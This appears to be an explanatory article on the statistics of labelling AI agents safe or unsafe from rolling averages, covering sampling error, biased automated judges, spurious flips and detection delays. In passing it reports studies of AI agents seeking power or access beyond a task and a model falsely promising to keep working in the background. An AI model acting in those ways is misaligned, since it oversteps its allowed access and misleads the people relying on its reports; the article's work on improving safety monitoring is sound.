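# Labelling AI systems safe or unsafe from rolling averages of noisy measurements

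## What a safe or unsafe label built on a rolling average says

A rolling-average safety status is a label, usually "safe" or "unsafe", that an operator gives an AI system by comparing the average of its latest test results with a fixed threshold. The operator repeats the same kind of test at regular intervals. Each new result replaces the oldest one in the average, and the label changes whenever the average crosses the threshold. Operators use an average because the same system, tested twice in the same way, rarely gives the same result.

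Companies that run AI systems already look for incidents in a similar way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how they rely on continuous monitoring for signals such as anomalies and threshold crossings, but finds no standardised requirements for that monitoring. If each company picks its own test, number of results to average and limit, "safe" can mean quite different things on two dashboards.

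### The parts of the rule

In this invented example, an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by running commands or using other software) gets 400 new test requests every day. Its operator calculates the percentage of each day's requests on which the agent takes a harmful action, and labels the agent unsafe when the average of the last seven daily percentages is above 5%.

The operator wants to know the *true rate*, the share of all requests of this kind on which the agent would act harmfully. Nobody can observe it, because that would require testing the agent on every possible request. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population, and the true score as the average over that population. A *measurement* is one noisy estimate of the true rate. If the agent acts harmfully on 23 of Tuesday's 400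 requests, Tuesday's measurement is 5.75%.

The *rolling average* is the mean of the latest $w$ measurements, which the operator recomputes whenever a new one arrives. With $m_t$ for the measurement on day $t$, it is

$$A_t = \frac{m_t + m_{t-1} + \dots + m_{t-w+1}}{w}$$

The number $w$ is the *window*, here seven days. The *limit* is the fixed value that the average is compared with, here 5%; many sources call it a threshold. The comparison gives the *status*, safe or unsafe, and a change of status is a *flip*. A flip is spurious if the true rate has not crossed the limit. The *detection delay* is the time between the true rate crossing the limit and the status changing. The limit is a choice. An agent with a true rate of 4.9% normally counts as safe under this rule, but it still acts harmfully on nearly 20 of every 400 requests.

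The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates when only chance separates them. For a share $p$ in a test of $n$ independent requests, Miller gives it as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a true rate of 5% and 400 requests this comes to 1.09 percentage points for one day. If the days are independent of one another, the rolling average has a smaller standard error:

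$$SE(A_t) = \frac{SE(m_t)}{\sqrt{w}}$$

The standard error is 0.41 percentage points for a 7-day average and 0.20 for a 30-day average. If an agent's true rate is exactly at the limit, its daily measurements will mostly fall between 3.9% and 6.1%, and its 7-day averages between 4.6% and 5.4%. This scatter alone can change the label. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of days, halving it takes four times as many days.

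These figures assume that the 400 requests are independent, but test items are often related. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when he accounted for this grouping and 0.44 when he didn't. Suppose the invented operator writes 40 new scenarios a day with ten variants of each, and outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2. Miller's formula for grouped questions then gives a standard error of 1.82 points for one day instead of 1.09, and 0.69 for seven days instead of 0.41.

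Turning a standard error into a range also assumes a roughly bell-shaped distribution. *Position* (2025) argues against that assumption for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. One day of the example, with 400 requests and about 20 harmful actions, is close to that threshold, while a week, with 2,800 requests and about 140 harmful actions, is well above it.

### Which errors averaging removes

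Averaging over days reduces only errors that vary from day to day, so an error that repeats stays in the average however long the window is. AI tests contain both kinds of error, which come from the choice of test items, randomness in the model's output, mistakes by human or automated graders, and faults in the test software.

Randomness in a model's output is easy to average out. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so the same request can end harmlessly one day and harmfully the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature (the parameter that controls how much chance enters the choice of words) to zero did not remove the variation, because the software that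 runs these models is not deterministic in practice. In one such setting, Qwen3-32B still scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. This randomness is independent from day to day, so averaging reduces it by the full factor of $\sqrt{w}$.

With test items, everything depends on whether the operator draws new ones. Miller splits the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, into a part that comes from differences between items ($V_{items}$: the model is likelier to fail on some than on others) and a part that comes from randomness in the answers to a given item ($V_{output}$). With $n$ fresh items a day, both parts shrink as the window grows. With the same $n$ items every day, only the output part does:

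$$\text{fresh: } \frac{V_{items}+V_{output}}{n\,w} \qquad\qquad \text{fixed: } \frac{V_{items}}{n}+\frac{V_{output}}{n\,w}$$

Miller derives the fixed form for a test that asks the model each question several times in a row. Rerunning one test set every day also repeats each question, but on different days.

In an invented example, each part supplies half the variance and the operator reuses the same 400 requests every day. The 7-day average then has a standard error of 0.82 points, compared with 0.41 for fresh requests. The 30-day average has a standard error of 0.78 points instead of 0.20, and no window brings it below 0.77. This larger error isn't visible on the chart, because daily readings on the fixed set scatter around their own mean by only 0.77 points, compared with 1.09 for fresh requests. The line therefore looks smoother even though it is typically farther from the true rate.

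Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same objection to training curves, which plot a model's score on one set of questions as its training proceeds. Repeated testing on the same questions never shows the error that came from choosing them, so an analyst has to infer it from how scores vary between questions. Wang also found that in comparisons between two models, output randomness is typically larger than the error from the choice of questions, which would make averaging more useful. This finding may not carry over to safety monitoring, because Wang's data all come from tests of correct answers, and harmful actions could well concentrate on a handful of requests.

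An operator may care only about performance on one fixed set of items, in which case the choice of items adds no error. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider error bars. A safe label from a fixed set supports a claim only about that set, but readers will nearly always take it as a claim about the wider universe.

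A safety test can include many runs but few distinct tasks. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and looked for power-seeking, such as acquiring access or resources that the task did not require. Each model completed 400 task runs, as many as the invented agent gets in a day, by repeating the same ten tasks in the same order forty times across four versions of the instructions. Forty more repetitions would reduce the error from the models' randomness but not the error from the choice of those ten tasks.

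Graders add errors of their own, and a steady grader tends to repeat them. Many tests now use a second language model as the judge. Its *sensitivity* $q_1$ is the chance that it flags a harmful action, and its *specificity* $q_0$ is the chance that it passes a harmless one. If $\theta$ is the true rate, the measured rate tends towards

$$p = \theta\,q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

which is the formula in Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, applied here to harmful actions. Take a judge that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. An agent with a true rate of 4% then measures 5.5% on average, and the rule will label it unsafe most of the time, with a longer window only making the verdict steadier. For this judge, a limit of 5% on the measurements amounts to a limit of about 3.4% on the true rate. When harmful actions are rare, the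 harmless ones are so numerous that a small share of false flags swamps the misses.

Azarm and colleagues saw this happen when their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged 51 of 2,800 task runs as power-seeking and human reviewers rejected 11 of the 51. The judge had wrongly flagged only about 0.4% of the harmless runs, but this raised the overall rate from 1.43% to 1.82%. The reviewers read only a sample of the runs that the judge had passed, so some power-seeking runs may not have been counted. The corrected rates ranged from 0% to 5.56% across the seven models. Under a 5% limit, the model with the highest rate would be labelled unsafe by a margin of about half a standard error, and even that is generous because it treats 400 runs of ten tasks as 400 independent requests.

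An operator can correct for a judge whose error rates it knows. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an adjustment that dates from 1978:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This correction turns the 5.5% above back into 4%. However, the operator has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from cases that humans have labelled, and the uncertainty in those estimates does not shrink as the test grows. If the operator estimates the 2% of false flags from 500 harmless actions, this alone adds a standard error of 0.68 percentage points by the formula of Lee and colleagues. That is more than the 0.41 points of the 7-day average, and it is the same error every day until someone labels new cases.

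Some of a judge's error repeats each time it grades the same item, and some arises anew. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulates different mixes of the two. Averaging helps with the error that arises anew. Adding more judges helps less than one might hope, according to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), because different models tend to go wrong on the same cases and a majority vote then confirms the mistake.

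Test software produces both temporary and permanent faults. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that pass rates on coding tasks drifted with the time of day, probably because response times vary with traffic, though the company had not measured the effect formally. Testing on several days helps average out this drift. In the same experiments, the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strictly enforced limits on computing resources to 0.5% without limits. If an operator leaves strict limits in place, they affect the results every day, so averaging does not remove their effect. In a test that counts harmful actions, a task that crashes early may well be counted as harmless.

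Bugs can cause far larger errors. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited 4,320 test runs in which agents had to make changes to a database. To find the right answer, the benchmark's scoring function loaded a reference solution into the database and did not restore what the agent had left there. Chen's own software scored each run after the session had ended, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. The recorded success rate was 94.3%, but replaying the agents' actions on a clean database gave 65.5%. The bug added between 24 and 34 points depending on the agent and changed which agent ranked first, and averaging daily scores over a year would not have removed the error.

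### Three questions behind one label

A safe or unsafe label shows only whether the recent average is above the limit, but readers also take it to show at least two other things: whether the true rate is above the limit now and whether the system has changed.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that over fifteen days the agent's counts of harmful actions, out of 400 requests a day, are 17, 22, 19, 16, 21, 18, 20, 27, 9, 7, 10, 6, 8, 30 and 35. The true rate, which the operator cannot see, is 4.8% for the first eight days. On day 9 the developer installs an update that lowers it to 2%, and on day 14 a faulty update raises it to 8%.

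| Day | 7-day average | Status | True rate | True rate above 5% now? | Has the agent changed in the past week? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.75% | safe | 4.8% | no | no |
| 8 | 5.11% | unsafe | 4.8% | no | no |
| 11 | 4.00% | safe | 2% | no | yes |
| 14 | 3.46% | safe | 8% | yes | yes |
| 15 | 3.75% | safe | 8% | yes | yes |

On day 8 the label changes to unsafe, although the agent is the same as the day before and its true rate is within the limit. On days 14 and 15 the agent is far more dangerous, but it is labelled safe and the average is lower than in the first week. If the agent then takes 32 harmful actions a day, the label changes to unsafe on day 17, a detection delay of three days.

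Bad luck explains day 8 but not day 14. The rolling average estimates the mean of the true rates over the whole window. On day 14, the window contains one day at 4.8%, five at 2% and one at 8%, so the mean is 3.26%. An operator with unlimited test requests and flawless graders would have measured the same figure and published the same label.

If the status is meant to support a claim about the true rate, the rule for changing it can require more than the average crossing the threshold. *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, a guide to the open-source statistics library MAPIE, describes a monitoring tool that raises a flag only once the lower end of the confidence interval for the error rate has passed the threshold. An ordinary 95% interval around day 8's 5.11% runs from about 4.3% to 5.9%, so this kind of rule would have left the agent's status at safe. It would not have made the day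 14 warning come any sooner.

Telling whether an agent has changed requires comparing it with its own past, not with the 5% limit. An agent that has acted harmfully on 8% of requests since its launch is above the limit but has not changed, which is why statisticians build separate detectors for change. A label flip that coincides with an update also does not show that the update caused it. In the invented series, the label returns to safe on day 9, the day of the helpful update, with an average of 4.64%. A typical day at the old rate, with 19 harmful actions, would have brought the average down to exactly 5% and also restored the safe label. The measuring equipment can change too. If the operator replaced a flawless grader with the automated judge described earlier, the charted average for an agent with a steady true rate of 4% would rise from 4% to about 5.5% within a week, and the label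 would probably turn unsafe.

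## Why the label flips when nothing has changed

On day 8 of the invented series, the agent's label changed to unsafe although its true rate had stayed at 4.8%. Before running any tests, an operator can calculate how many such flips to expect.

### How often chance flips the label

Suppose that the true rate never moves and that the daily measurements are independent and scatter around it in a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Today's rolling average and yesterday's share $w-1$ of their $w$ measurements. Their covariance is therefore $(w-1)\sigma^2/w^2$, and each average has a variance of $\sigma^2/w$. Dividing one by the other gives the correlation between the two averages:

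$$\rho = \frac{(w-1)\,\sigma^2/w^2}{\sigma^2/w} = \frac{w-1}{w}$$

For a 7-day window this is 0.857. The label flips when two consecutive averages fall on opposite sides of the limit, and if the true rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of that on any given day is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{w-1}{w}\right)$$

This is a special case of a result that *Zero-Crossing Statistics for Non-Markovian Time Series* (Nyberg, Lizana and Ambjörnsson, 2017) credits to Stephen Rice, who published it in 1945. The arccosine comes from geometry. Two normal variables with correlation $\rho$ behave like the perpendicular projections of one random point onto two lines that meet at an angle $\theta$, where $\cos\theta = \rho$. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the intersection. Its two projections have opposite signs only if it lies in one of two wedges, each $\theta$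 wide. The wedges take up $2\theta$ of the circle's $2\pi$, so the chance of opposite signs is $\theta/\pi$.

The table gives the results for an agent whose true rate is exactly at the limit.

| Window (days) | Correlation of consecutive averages | Chance of a flip per day | Flips per year | Average days between flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 183 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.857 | 17.2% | 63 | 5.8 |
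| 14 | 0.929 | 12.1% | 44 | 8.3 |
| 28 | 0.964 | 8.5% | 31 | 11.7 |
| 30 | 0.967 | 8.2% | 30 | 12.1 |
| 90 | 0.989 | 4.7% | 17 | 21.1 |

With a one-day window, the label is equally likely to be "safe" or "unsafe". A 7-day window removes about two thirds of the flips, but extending it to 28 days only halves the number that remain.

A longer window shrinks the average's daily changes more than it shrinks the average's distance from the true rate. The average typically moves by $\sigma\sqrt{2}/w$ from one day to the next, and its typical distance from the true rate is $\sigma/\sqrt{w}$. If the window is four times as long, the daily changes are a quarter as large, but the typical distance is still half as large. The changes are therefore half as large relative to that distance, so the average crosses the true rate about half as often.

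Flips also cluster, because the average is usually still close to the limit just after crossing it and can easily cross back. With a 7-day window, a flip has a 28% chance of being reversed the next day, compared with a 17% chance of a flip on any given day. Nyberg and colleagues derive an approximation for how much the yearly total varies, which they tested on simulated series of a somewhat different kind. For the 7-day average, it gives a standard deviation of between 7 and 8 flips. Two operators with identical agents at the limit could easily count 55 and 70 flips in the same year by chance.

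On a chart, spurious flips can look like real changes. With a 30-day window and a true rate at the limit, the average unsafe spell lasts 12 days, long enough for someone to look for a cause and wrongly believe they have found one. A century ago, the Soviet statistician Eugen Slutsky applied moving averages to numbers drawn in a lottery. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *The Meaning of Slutsky*, calculations like those that economists used to reveal trends turned the random numbers into waves that nobody could tell apart from business cycles. Averaging creates these waves because neighbouring averages share most of their data, so one high reading raises all $w$ averages that contain it.

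### How distance from the limit helps

An agent whose true rate is well away from the limit flips much less. Let $d$ be the distance between the true rate and the limit, in standard errors of the rolling average. Rice's formula for continuous curves, which *Level crossings and other level functionals of stationary Gaussian processes* reproduces in a survey of the field, contains the factor $e^{-d^2/2}$. It also works well for daily averages:

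$$P(\text{flip at distance } d) \approx P(\text{flip at the limit}) \times e^{-d^2/2}$$

For the 7-day window, this approximation is about 1% too high at $d=1$ and 5% at $d=2$. The table below uses the exact values, and its true rates are for the invented agent with 400 requests a day and a limit of 5%.

| Distance $d$ | True rate | Share of days with an unsafe label | Flips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
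| 0 | 5.0% | 50% | 63 |
| 1 | 4.6% | 16% | 38 |
| 2 | 4.2% | 2% | 8 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 0.1% | fewer than 1 |

For the label to stay the same for a year, the developer has to bring the true rate down to about 3.9%, more than a percentage point below the official limit. A developer who works on an agent only until the label turns safe may well stop long before that. An operator who follows many systems will see frequent flips even if each system is a comfortable distance from the limit. Twenty agents at $d=2$ would together produce about 160 spurious flips a year, or three a week.

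The label also flips for agents above the limit, where this is more dangerous. An agent with a true rate of 5.4% is always over the limit, but it is labelled safe about one day in six.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives a small real example of how a score's distance from the cut-off affects whether its label flips. It tested Jev, an automated judge that estimates the probability that an answer meets a grading criterion and converts this to a yes or no at a cut-off of 0.5. The same version of Jev graded the same material five times in one day. Depending on how the question was framed, only 4% to 36% of the cases received identical probabilities all five times. On a set of chemistry answers, however, only about 3% of the verdicts ever changed, all in cases whose average probability was within 0.1 of the cut-off. Jev's scores are not rolling averages, but a fixed cut-off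 acts on them in the same way.

A longer window removes a larger share of the flips when the true rate is further from the limit. If the true rate is at the limit, moving from a 7-day window to a 30-day one cuts the flips from 63 a year to 30. At a true rate of 4.6%, the same change cuts them from about 38 to about 3, because the standard error falls from 0.40 points to 0.19, which puts the agent two standard errors from the limit instead of one. However, the longer window gives a later warning if the agent really does get worse.

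### When days are not independent

These figures assume that each day's error is independent of the previous days' errors. In practice an error can last for several days, for example when a fault in the test software goes unrepaired over a weekend. If the readings are normally distributed and their statistical properties stay constant, Rice's formula still works, because it depends only on the correlation between consecutive averages.

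Correlated daily errors make the label steadier for agents at the limit but less steady for agents safely below it. In an invented example, each day's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on. Compared with independent errors, this raises the correlation between consecutive 7-day averages from 0.857 to 0.942, and the label of an agent exactly at the limit flips about 40 times a year instead of 63. But the standard error of the average also grows from 0.41 to 0.64 points. An agent with a true rate of 4.2% is then only 1.3 standard errors below the limit instead of two, and its label flips about 17 times a year instead of 8.

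An error that never changes moves the whole series up or down and causes no flips by itself. In the fixed set of 400 requests from the previous section, the choice of items alone contributes a standard error of 0.77 points. If that choice pushes the measurements up by 0.77 points, an agent with a true rate of exactly 5% will have an average measured rate of 5.77%. The 7-day averages scatter around this figure by only 0.29 points, so the label will be "unsafe" almost all the time and flip about twice a year. With fresh requests the label would flip 63 times a year, which better reflects an agent at the limit. An operator who sees few flips can't conclude that the label is accurate.

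A model's scores can rise and fall on a regular schedule even when the model stays the same. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of the language model GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. Across 6,930 answers they found no upward or downward trend, but about 20% of the variation in average scores followed daily and weekly rhythms. These rhythms moved the score by about 14% of the full scale from peak to trough. Daily averages differed noticeably between days of the week, while weekly averages barely changed.

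A 7-day window cancels out a regular weekly rhythm because it always contains each day of the week once. A 10-day window contains three days of the week twice, and which three changes every day, so the rhythm still affects the average and can push it over the limit at regular intervals. No window removes the daily rhythm if the operator always tests at the same hour. The average then describes the agent only at that hour, and users at other hours may see different behaviour.

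A flip caused by such a rhythm may reflect a real change. If an agent behaves worse on busy days, its true rate changes too and may cross the limit. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that providers use cheaper ways of running the model when demand is high, but their study didn't test this. It also covered only one problem and measured the quality of answers, so whether harmful actions follow a similar rhythm is an open question.

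### How an old reading can flip the label

So far the flips have come from the average as a whole. On any particular day, only two measurements decide whether it moves, the one that enters the window and the one that leaves:

$$A_t - A_{t-1} = \frac{m_t - m_{t-w}}{w}$$

The measurement entering the rolling average and the one leaving it have the same weight. The label can therefore change today because a measurement from a week ago has just dropped out of the calculation, which is called the exit effect.

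Suppose the agent measures 4.5% every day except for one day at 12%. On that day the 7-day average rises to

$$\frac{6 \times 4.5 + 12}{7} = 5.57$$

and the label turns unsafe. Over the next six days the agent measures 4.5% again, but the average stays at 5.57% because the bad day is still in the window. On the seventh day after the bad reading it leaves, the average falls to 4.5% and the label returns to safe. The label has been unsafe for exactly seven days, a duration that comes from the window and contains no information about how long the problem lasted. (Sampling chance would practically never produce a 12% day at a true rate of 4.5%. A faulty grader, an unusual batch of requests or a real problem that lasted one day would be likelier explanations.)

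The label can even return to safe on a day when the agent's measurement is well above the limit. Suppose the measurement is 7% on the day the 12% reading drops out of the average. That is the worst result in a week, but the new average is 4.86%, so the label changes to safe.

The label can also turn unsafe after a good measurement. Suppose a 7-day window contains one unusually good day at 2%, followed by six days at 5.25%. The average is 4.79% and the label is safe. The next day's measurement is 4.5%, better than any of the previous six, but it replaces the 2% reading, so the average rises to 5.14% and the label turns unsafe. For an agent exactly at the limit, with a 7-day window and independent normal errors, about one in seven changes to unsafe happens on a day whose own measurement is below the limit.

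Engineers who run online services also face this problem. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's handbook for such engineers, describes several alert rules for a service with a service-level objective (SLO) of answering 99.9% of requests correctly. One rule raises an alert when the error rate over the last 36 hours is above 0.1%. If the service fails completely, the alert starts after about two minutes, but it continues for the next 36 hours even if engineers repair the fault at once. Google calls the time an alert continues after a repair the reset time, and warns that a long one can confuse people or lead them to ignore problems.

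Google's remedy is to alert only while a second, much shorter average is also above the threshold. It suggests making the short window one twelfth as long as the main one, such as five minutes for a one-hour window. The alert then stops about five minutes after the errors do, instead of an hour. This works for a service that handles a constant stream of requests. But if an operator tests once a day, the shortest possible window is a single measurement, which is about equally likely to fall on either side of the limit when the true rate is near it. In the example with the 12% day, the extra condition would have ended the unsafe status after one day. For an agent that hovers around the limit, it would again expose the label to the noise in the daily measurements.

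### Rare but severe failures

The bell-shaped curve is a poor approximation when failures are rare. An operator may tolerate some minor harmful actions but set a far stricter limit for severe ones, such as deleting a customer's data.

Suppose the true rate of severe actions is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, and the limit is twice that, 0.02%. The operator still tests 400 requests a day, or 2,800 a week. The agent is well within the limit. But a single severe action among 2,800 requests makes the weekly average 0.036%, so one event is enough to turn the label unsafe, and it stays unsafe until that event leaves the window seven days later. The chance of at least one event in any given week is

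$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{2800} \approx 24\%$$

so the agent carries an unsafe label about a quarter of the time. The label changes to unsafe about eleven times a year, and each spell lasts eight days on average (a second event sometimes extends it).

With these numbers, the weekly average can be 0%, 0.036%, 0.071% and so on, but nothing in between, so a limit of 0.02% produces the same labels as any other limit from 0% to just under 0.036%. The system is labelled unsafe if anything severe happened in the past week.

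The label also often misses agents that are over the limit. An agent with a true rate of 0.05%, two and a half times the limit, takes no severe actions in about one week in four and is then labelled safe. The compliant agent is labelled unsafe about as often.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, show how many samples it takes to detect rare behaviour. They had five OpenAI models write new replies in roughly 100,000 publicly available conversations and used an automated judge to look for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour. One event in 100,000 is a measured rate of 0.001%, but the true rate has to be about 0.003% for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. By the same rule of thumb, the invented operator's 2,800 requests would have a 95% chance of revealing a severe action only if the true rate were above about 0.11%, more than five times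 the limit. At 400 requests a day, the operator would need 250 days to reach 100,000.

OpenAI reported a problem with small counts in its system card (a safety report) for the GPT-5.6 models. One of its tests measures how well a second model can predict misbehaviour from an AI's written reasoning. The score appeared to get worse with the new model for one kind of misbehaviour, promising to keep working in the background without any means of doing so. But the new model made such promises much less often, so each data point contained only two to five cases, and those were unusually difficult. OpenAI called the apparent decline highly uncertain. A dashboard with a fixed limit could have issued a warning even though the model's behaviour had improved.

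Ignoring single events isn't a good answer either. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a model in use often receives orders of magnitude more requests than its developers tested, and that for the gravest risks even one failure can be catastrophic. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an agent that handles a million daily requests would take about 100 severe actions a day. A single severe action in a test can't show that the true rate has crossed 0.02%, but its details can reveal a fault that no average would, so an operator should investigate it whatever the system's label.

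Google describes the same problem for services with few users. If a service receives ten requests an hour, one failed request gives an hourly error rate of 10%, and an alert for a 99.9% target goes off immediately. Google's suggestions include sending artificial requests, monitoring several related services as one, and choosing a less strict target or a longer window. Each has a counterpart in AI testing, and each has a drawback. More test requests help most directly, but Google warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures that affect real users. Pooling several kinds of severe action gives larger counts, but one kind could then become much more common without changing the total much. With a longer window of 13 days, or 5,200 requests, it takes two events to pass the limit, but the compliant agent would still be labelled unsafe almost 10% of the time.

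### What random alarms did at Meta

Experience at Meta suggests that spurious flips lead people to start ignoring the correct ones too. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic checks that determine whether a change to the company's software may spread to more machines. At each stage, the system collects figures such as error rates and processor load from the machines already running the new version and compares them with thresholds. If a check fails, most of Meta's release systems restore the previous version, and some pause until an engineer has looked at the problem.

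Some of these checks ran on groups of machines too small to give a meaningful reading, and their results "crossed thresholds at random". Others had thresholds so tight that ordinary fluctuation set them off, and still others reacted to faults in other teams' services. When most alarms turned out to be false, engineers stopped investigating them. False alarms also held up releases, so other changes queued up and more half-finished updates sat on Meta's machines. They made more work for on-call engineers, some of whom tried to have the checks deleted. KL and colleagues conclude that a check that often fires without a real problem is worse than no check.

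The system's basic design already offered ways to avoid noisy comparisons. Service owners can exclude the smallest groups of machines from a check, and they can compare updated machines with similar ones still running the old version instead of using a fixed limit. Daily and weekly swings in traffic then affect both groups and largely cancel out. An AI operator could similarly test the current version of an agent and an older one on the same requests, though this would show whether the agent had got worse but not whether it was within the limit.

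Meta responded to the false alarms by estimating how often each check is wrong. A daily process compares each verdict with what happened afterwards, such as whether engineers later released the same change again. Before changing a check, its owner can replay the new version on 30 days of past data, including known incidents, to see which alarms it would have raised. Most owners never changed the default checks, so Meta improved those too.

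Within a year, the false positive rate across the company fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the company's figure was only about 0.5% too low. These are software checks, and the evidence comes from the people who built them, but the engineers' reaction probably has little to do with what the alarms were about. KL and colleagues don't report how the number of missed faults changed over the same year. They do warn that engineers trying to silence a check can loosen it so much that it never fires and catches nothing.

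## Why the label changes late

In the invented series, the label did not turn unsafe until three days after the faulty update on day 14, because the averaging window still included measurements from before the update. An operator can calculate such delays in advance, as well as the number of spurious flips.

### After a sudden change

Suppose the true rate jumps from $a$, which is below the limit $L$, to $b$, which is above it. After $k$ measurements at the new rate, the window contains $k$ new measurements and $w-k$ old ones. Apart from noise, the average is then

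$$A = \frac{(w-k)\,a + k\,b}{w} = a + \frac{k}{w}(b-a)$$

This is above the limit when

$$k > w\,\frac{L-a}{b-a}$$

If the true rate jumps from 3% to 7% and the limit is 5%, the average exceeds the limit once more than half of its measurements come from after the jump. With one test a day, that takes four measurements for a 7-day average and sixteen for a 30-day average. The delays are therefore 4 and 16 days if the jump comes just after a test, and a day less if it comes just before one, as on day 14. An operator who tests once a week and averages the same number of tests waits four or sixteen weeks.

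Noise moves these dates slightly. With 400 requests a day, the 7-day label turns unsafe by the third measurement in about a quarter of cases, by the fourth in three quarters, and by the fifth almost always. If the agent handles 100,000 real requests a day, the jump causes 4,000 more harmful actions a day, so 48,000 of them occur during the 30-day window's extra twelve days of delay.

The label changes sooner after a larger jump. A jump from 3% to 20% changes the 7-day label after one measurement and the 30-day label after four, while a jump from 3% to 5.5% takes six and 25. The label changes later if the agent's earlier results were better. An agent that goes from 4.5% to 7% is labelled unsafe after two measurements with the 7-day window and seven with the 30-day window. An agent that goes from 1% to 7% is labelled unsafe after five and 21, even though it has deteriorated far more.

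Some problems end before they change the label. If the agent's true rate rises from 3% to 7% for two weeks and then returns to 3%, the 30-day average peaks at about 4.9% and the label stays "safe" throughout.

Recovery lags for the same reason. After a repair brings the true rate back from $b$ to $a$, the label returns to safe once

$$k \geq w\,\frac{b-L}{b-a}$$

When the rate of harmful actions falls from 7% to 3%, the label returns to safe after four measurements with the 7-day window and fifteen with the 30-day window (an average of exactly 5% counts as safe). The wait is longer after a larger problem. Suppose an agent that normally acts harmfully on 3% of requests does so on 20% for four days before its developer repairs it. The 30-day label turns unsafe on the fourth day and stays unsafe for 27 days, although the agent is working properly again for the last 26 of them.

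Because the label changes late, a developer who uses it to judge a repair may undo one that worked. Comparing individual daily tests can reveal an improvement much sooner. A test at 7% before the repair and one at 3% after it typically differ by 2.6 times the standard error of the difference, so the developer has fairly good evidence of an improvement the day after the repair.

### While the true rate keeps rising

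If the true rate rises by a constant amount $g$ between measurements, the measurement taken $i$ readings ago is lower than the current rate by $g\,i$, apart from noise. Averaging over the window gives

$$A_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}(r_t - g\,i) = r_t - g\,\frac{w-1}{2}$$

where $r_t$ is the current true rate. The average equals the true rate of $(w-1)/2$ readings ago, because that is the average age of the measurements in the window. The lag is 3 days for a 7-day window and 14.5 days for a 30-day window, however fast the rate rises. But a faster rise makes the average more wrong. If the true rate goes up by 0.1 points a day, it has already reached 6.45% when the 30-day average gets to 5%.

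When the true rate rises very slowly, noise can hide the lag. With a 7-day average, a true rate rising by 0.01 points a day stays within one standard error of the limit for about 82 days. The label will flip about a dozen times in that period, and the date of the first unsafe label depends mostly on chance.

Many AI measures grow exponentially, which means that they double in a fixed time $D$. If measurements are frequent, the trailing average as a share of the current value is

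$$\frac{A_t}{x_t} = \frac{1-2^{-w/D}}{(w/D)\ln 2}$$

with $x_t$ for the current value and $w$ and $D$ in the same unit of time. For a 12-month window and a quantity that doubles every four months, $w/D$ is 3 and the share is 0.875/2.079, or 42%. The quantity was at 42% of its current value five months ago, so the average runs five months behind. When it reaches a fixed limit, the quantity itself is already at 2.4 times that limit. (With only one measurement a month, the average shows 46% and lags by 4.5 months.)

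A doubling time of four months is realistic. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 197 days for the full series. METR publishes a separate value for each model, but a 12-month trailing average of a measure that doubles every 131 days would be 44% of the current value and lag by about five months.

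A rule that applies only once such an average reaches a limit may therefore take effect when the systems are already far beyond it. Shorter windows reduce this delay but do not remove it. EU law averages the monthly users of large online platforms over six months. If a number doubled every four months, its average over six monthly figures would be 68% of the latest month's value.

An analyst who knows the growth rate can correct the average by dividing it by its expected share of the current value. For a 12-month average, this means multiplying by 2.3 at METR's shorter doubling time and by 1.8 at the longer one. The correction assumes that growth has continued at the same pace, but a monitor should be checking whether it has.

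### Why no window improves both

The table puts flips, calculated as in the previous section, and delays together for the invented agent.

| Window (days) | Flips per year at a true rate of 5% | Flips per year at 4.6% | Measurements needed after a jump from 3% to 7% | Lag during a steady rise (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 | 166 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 63 | 38 | 4 | 3 |
| 30 | 30 | 3 | 16 | 14.5 |

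The one-day window's fast warning is also unreliable. Even when the true rate is 7%, about 7% of single days have 20 or fewer harmful actions and so get a safe label.

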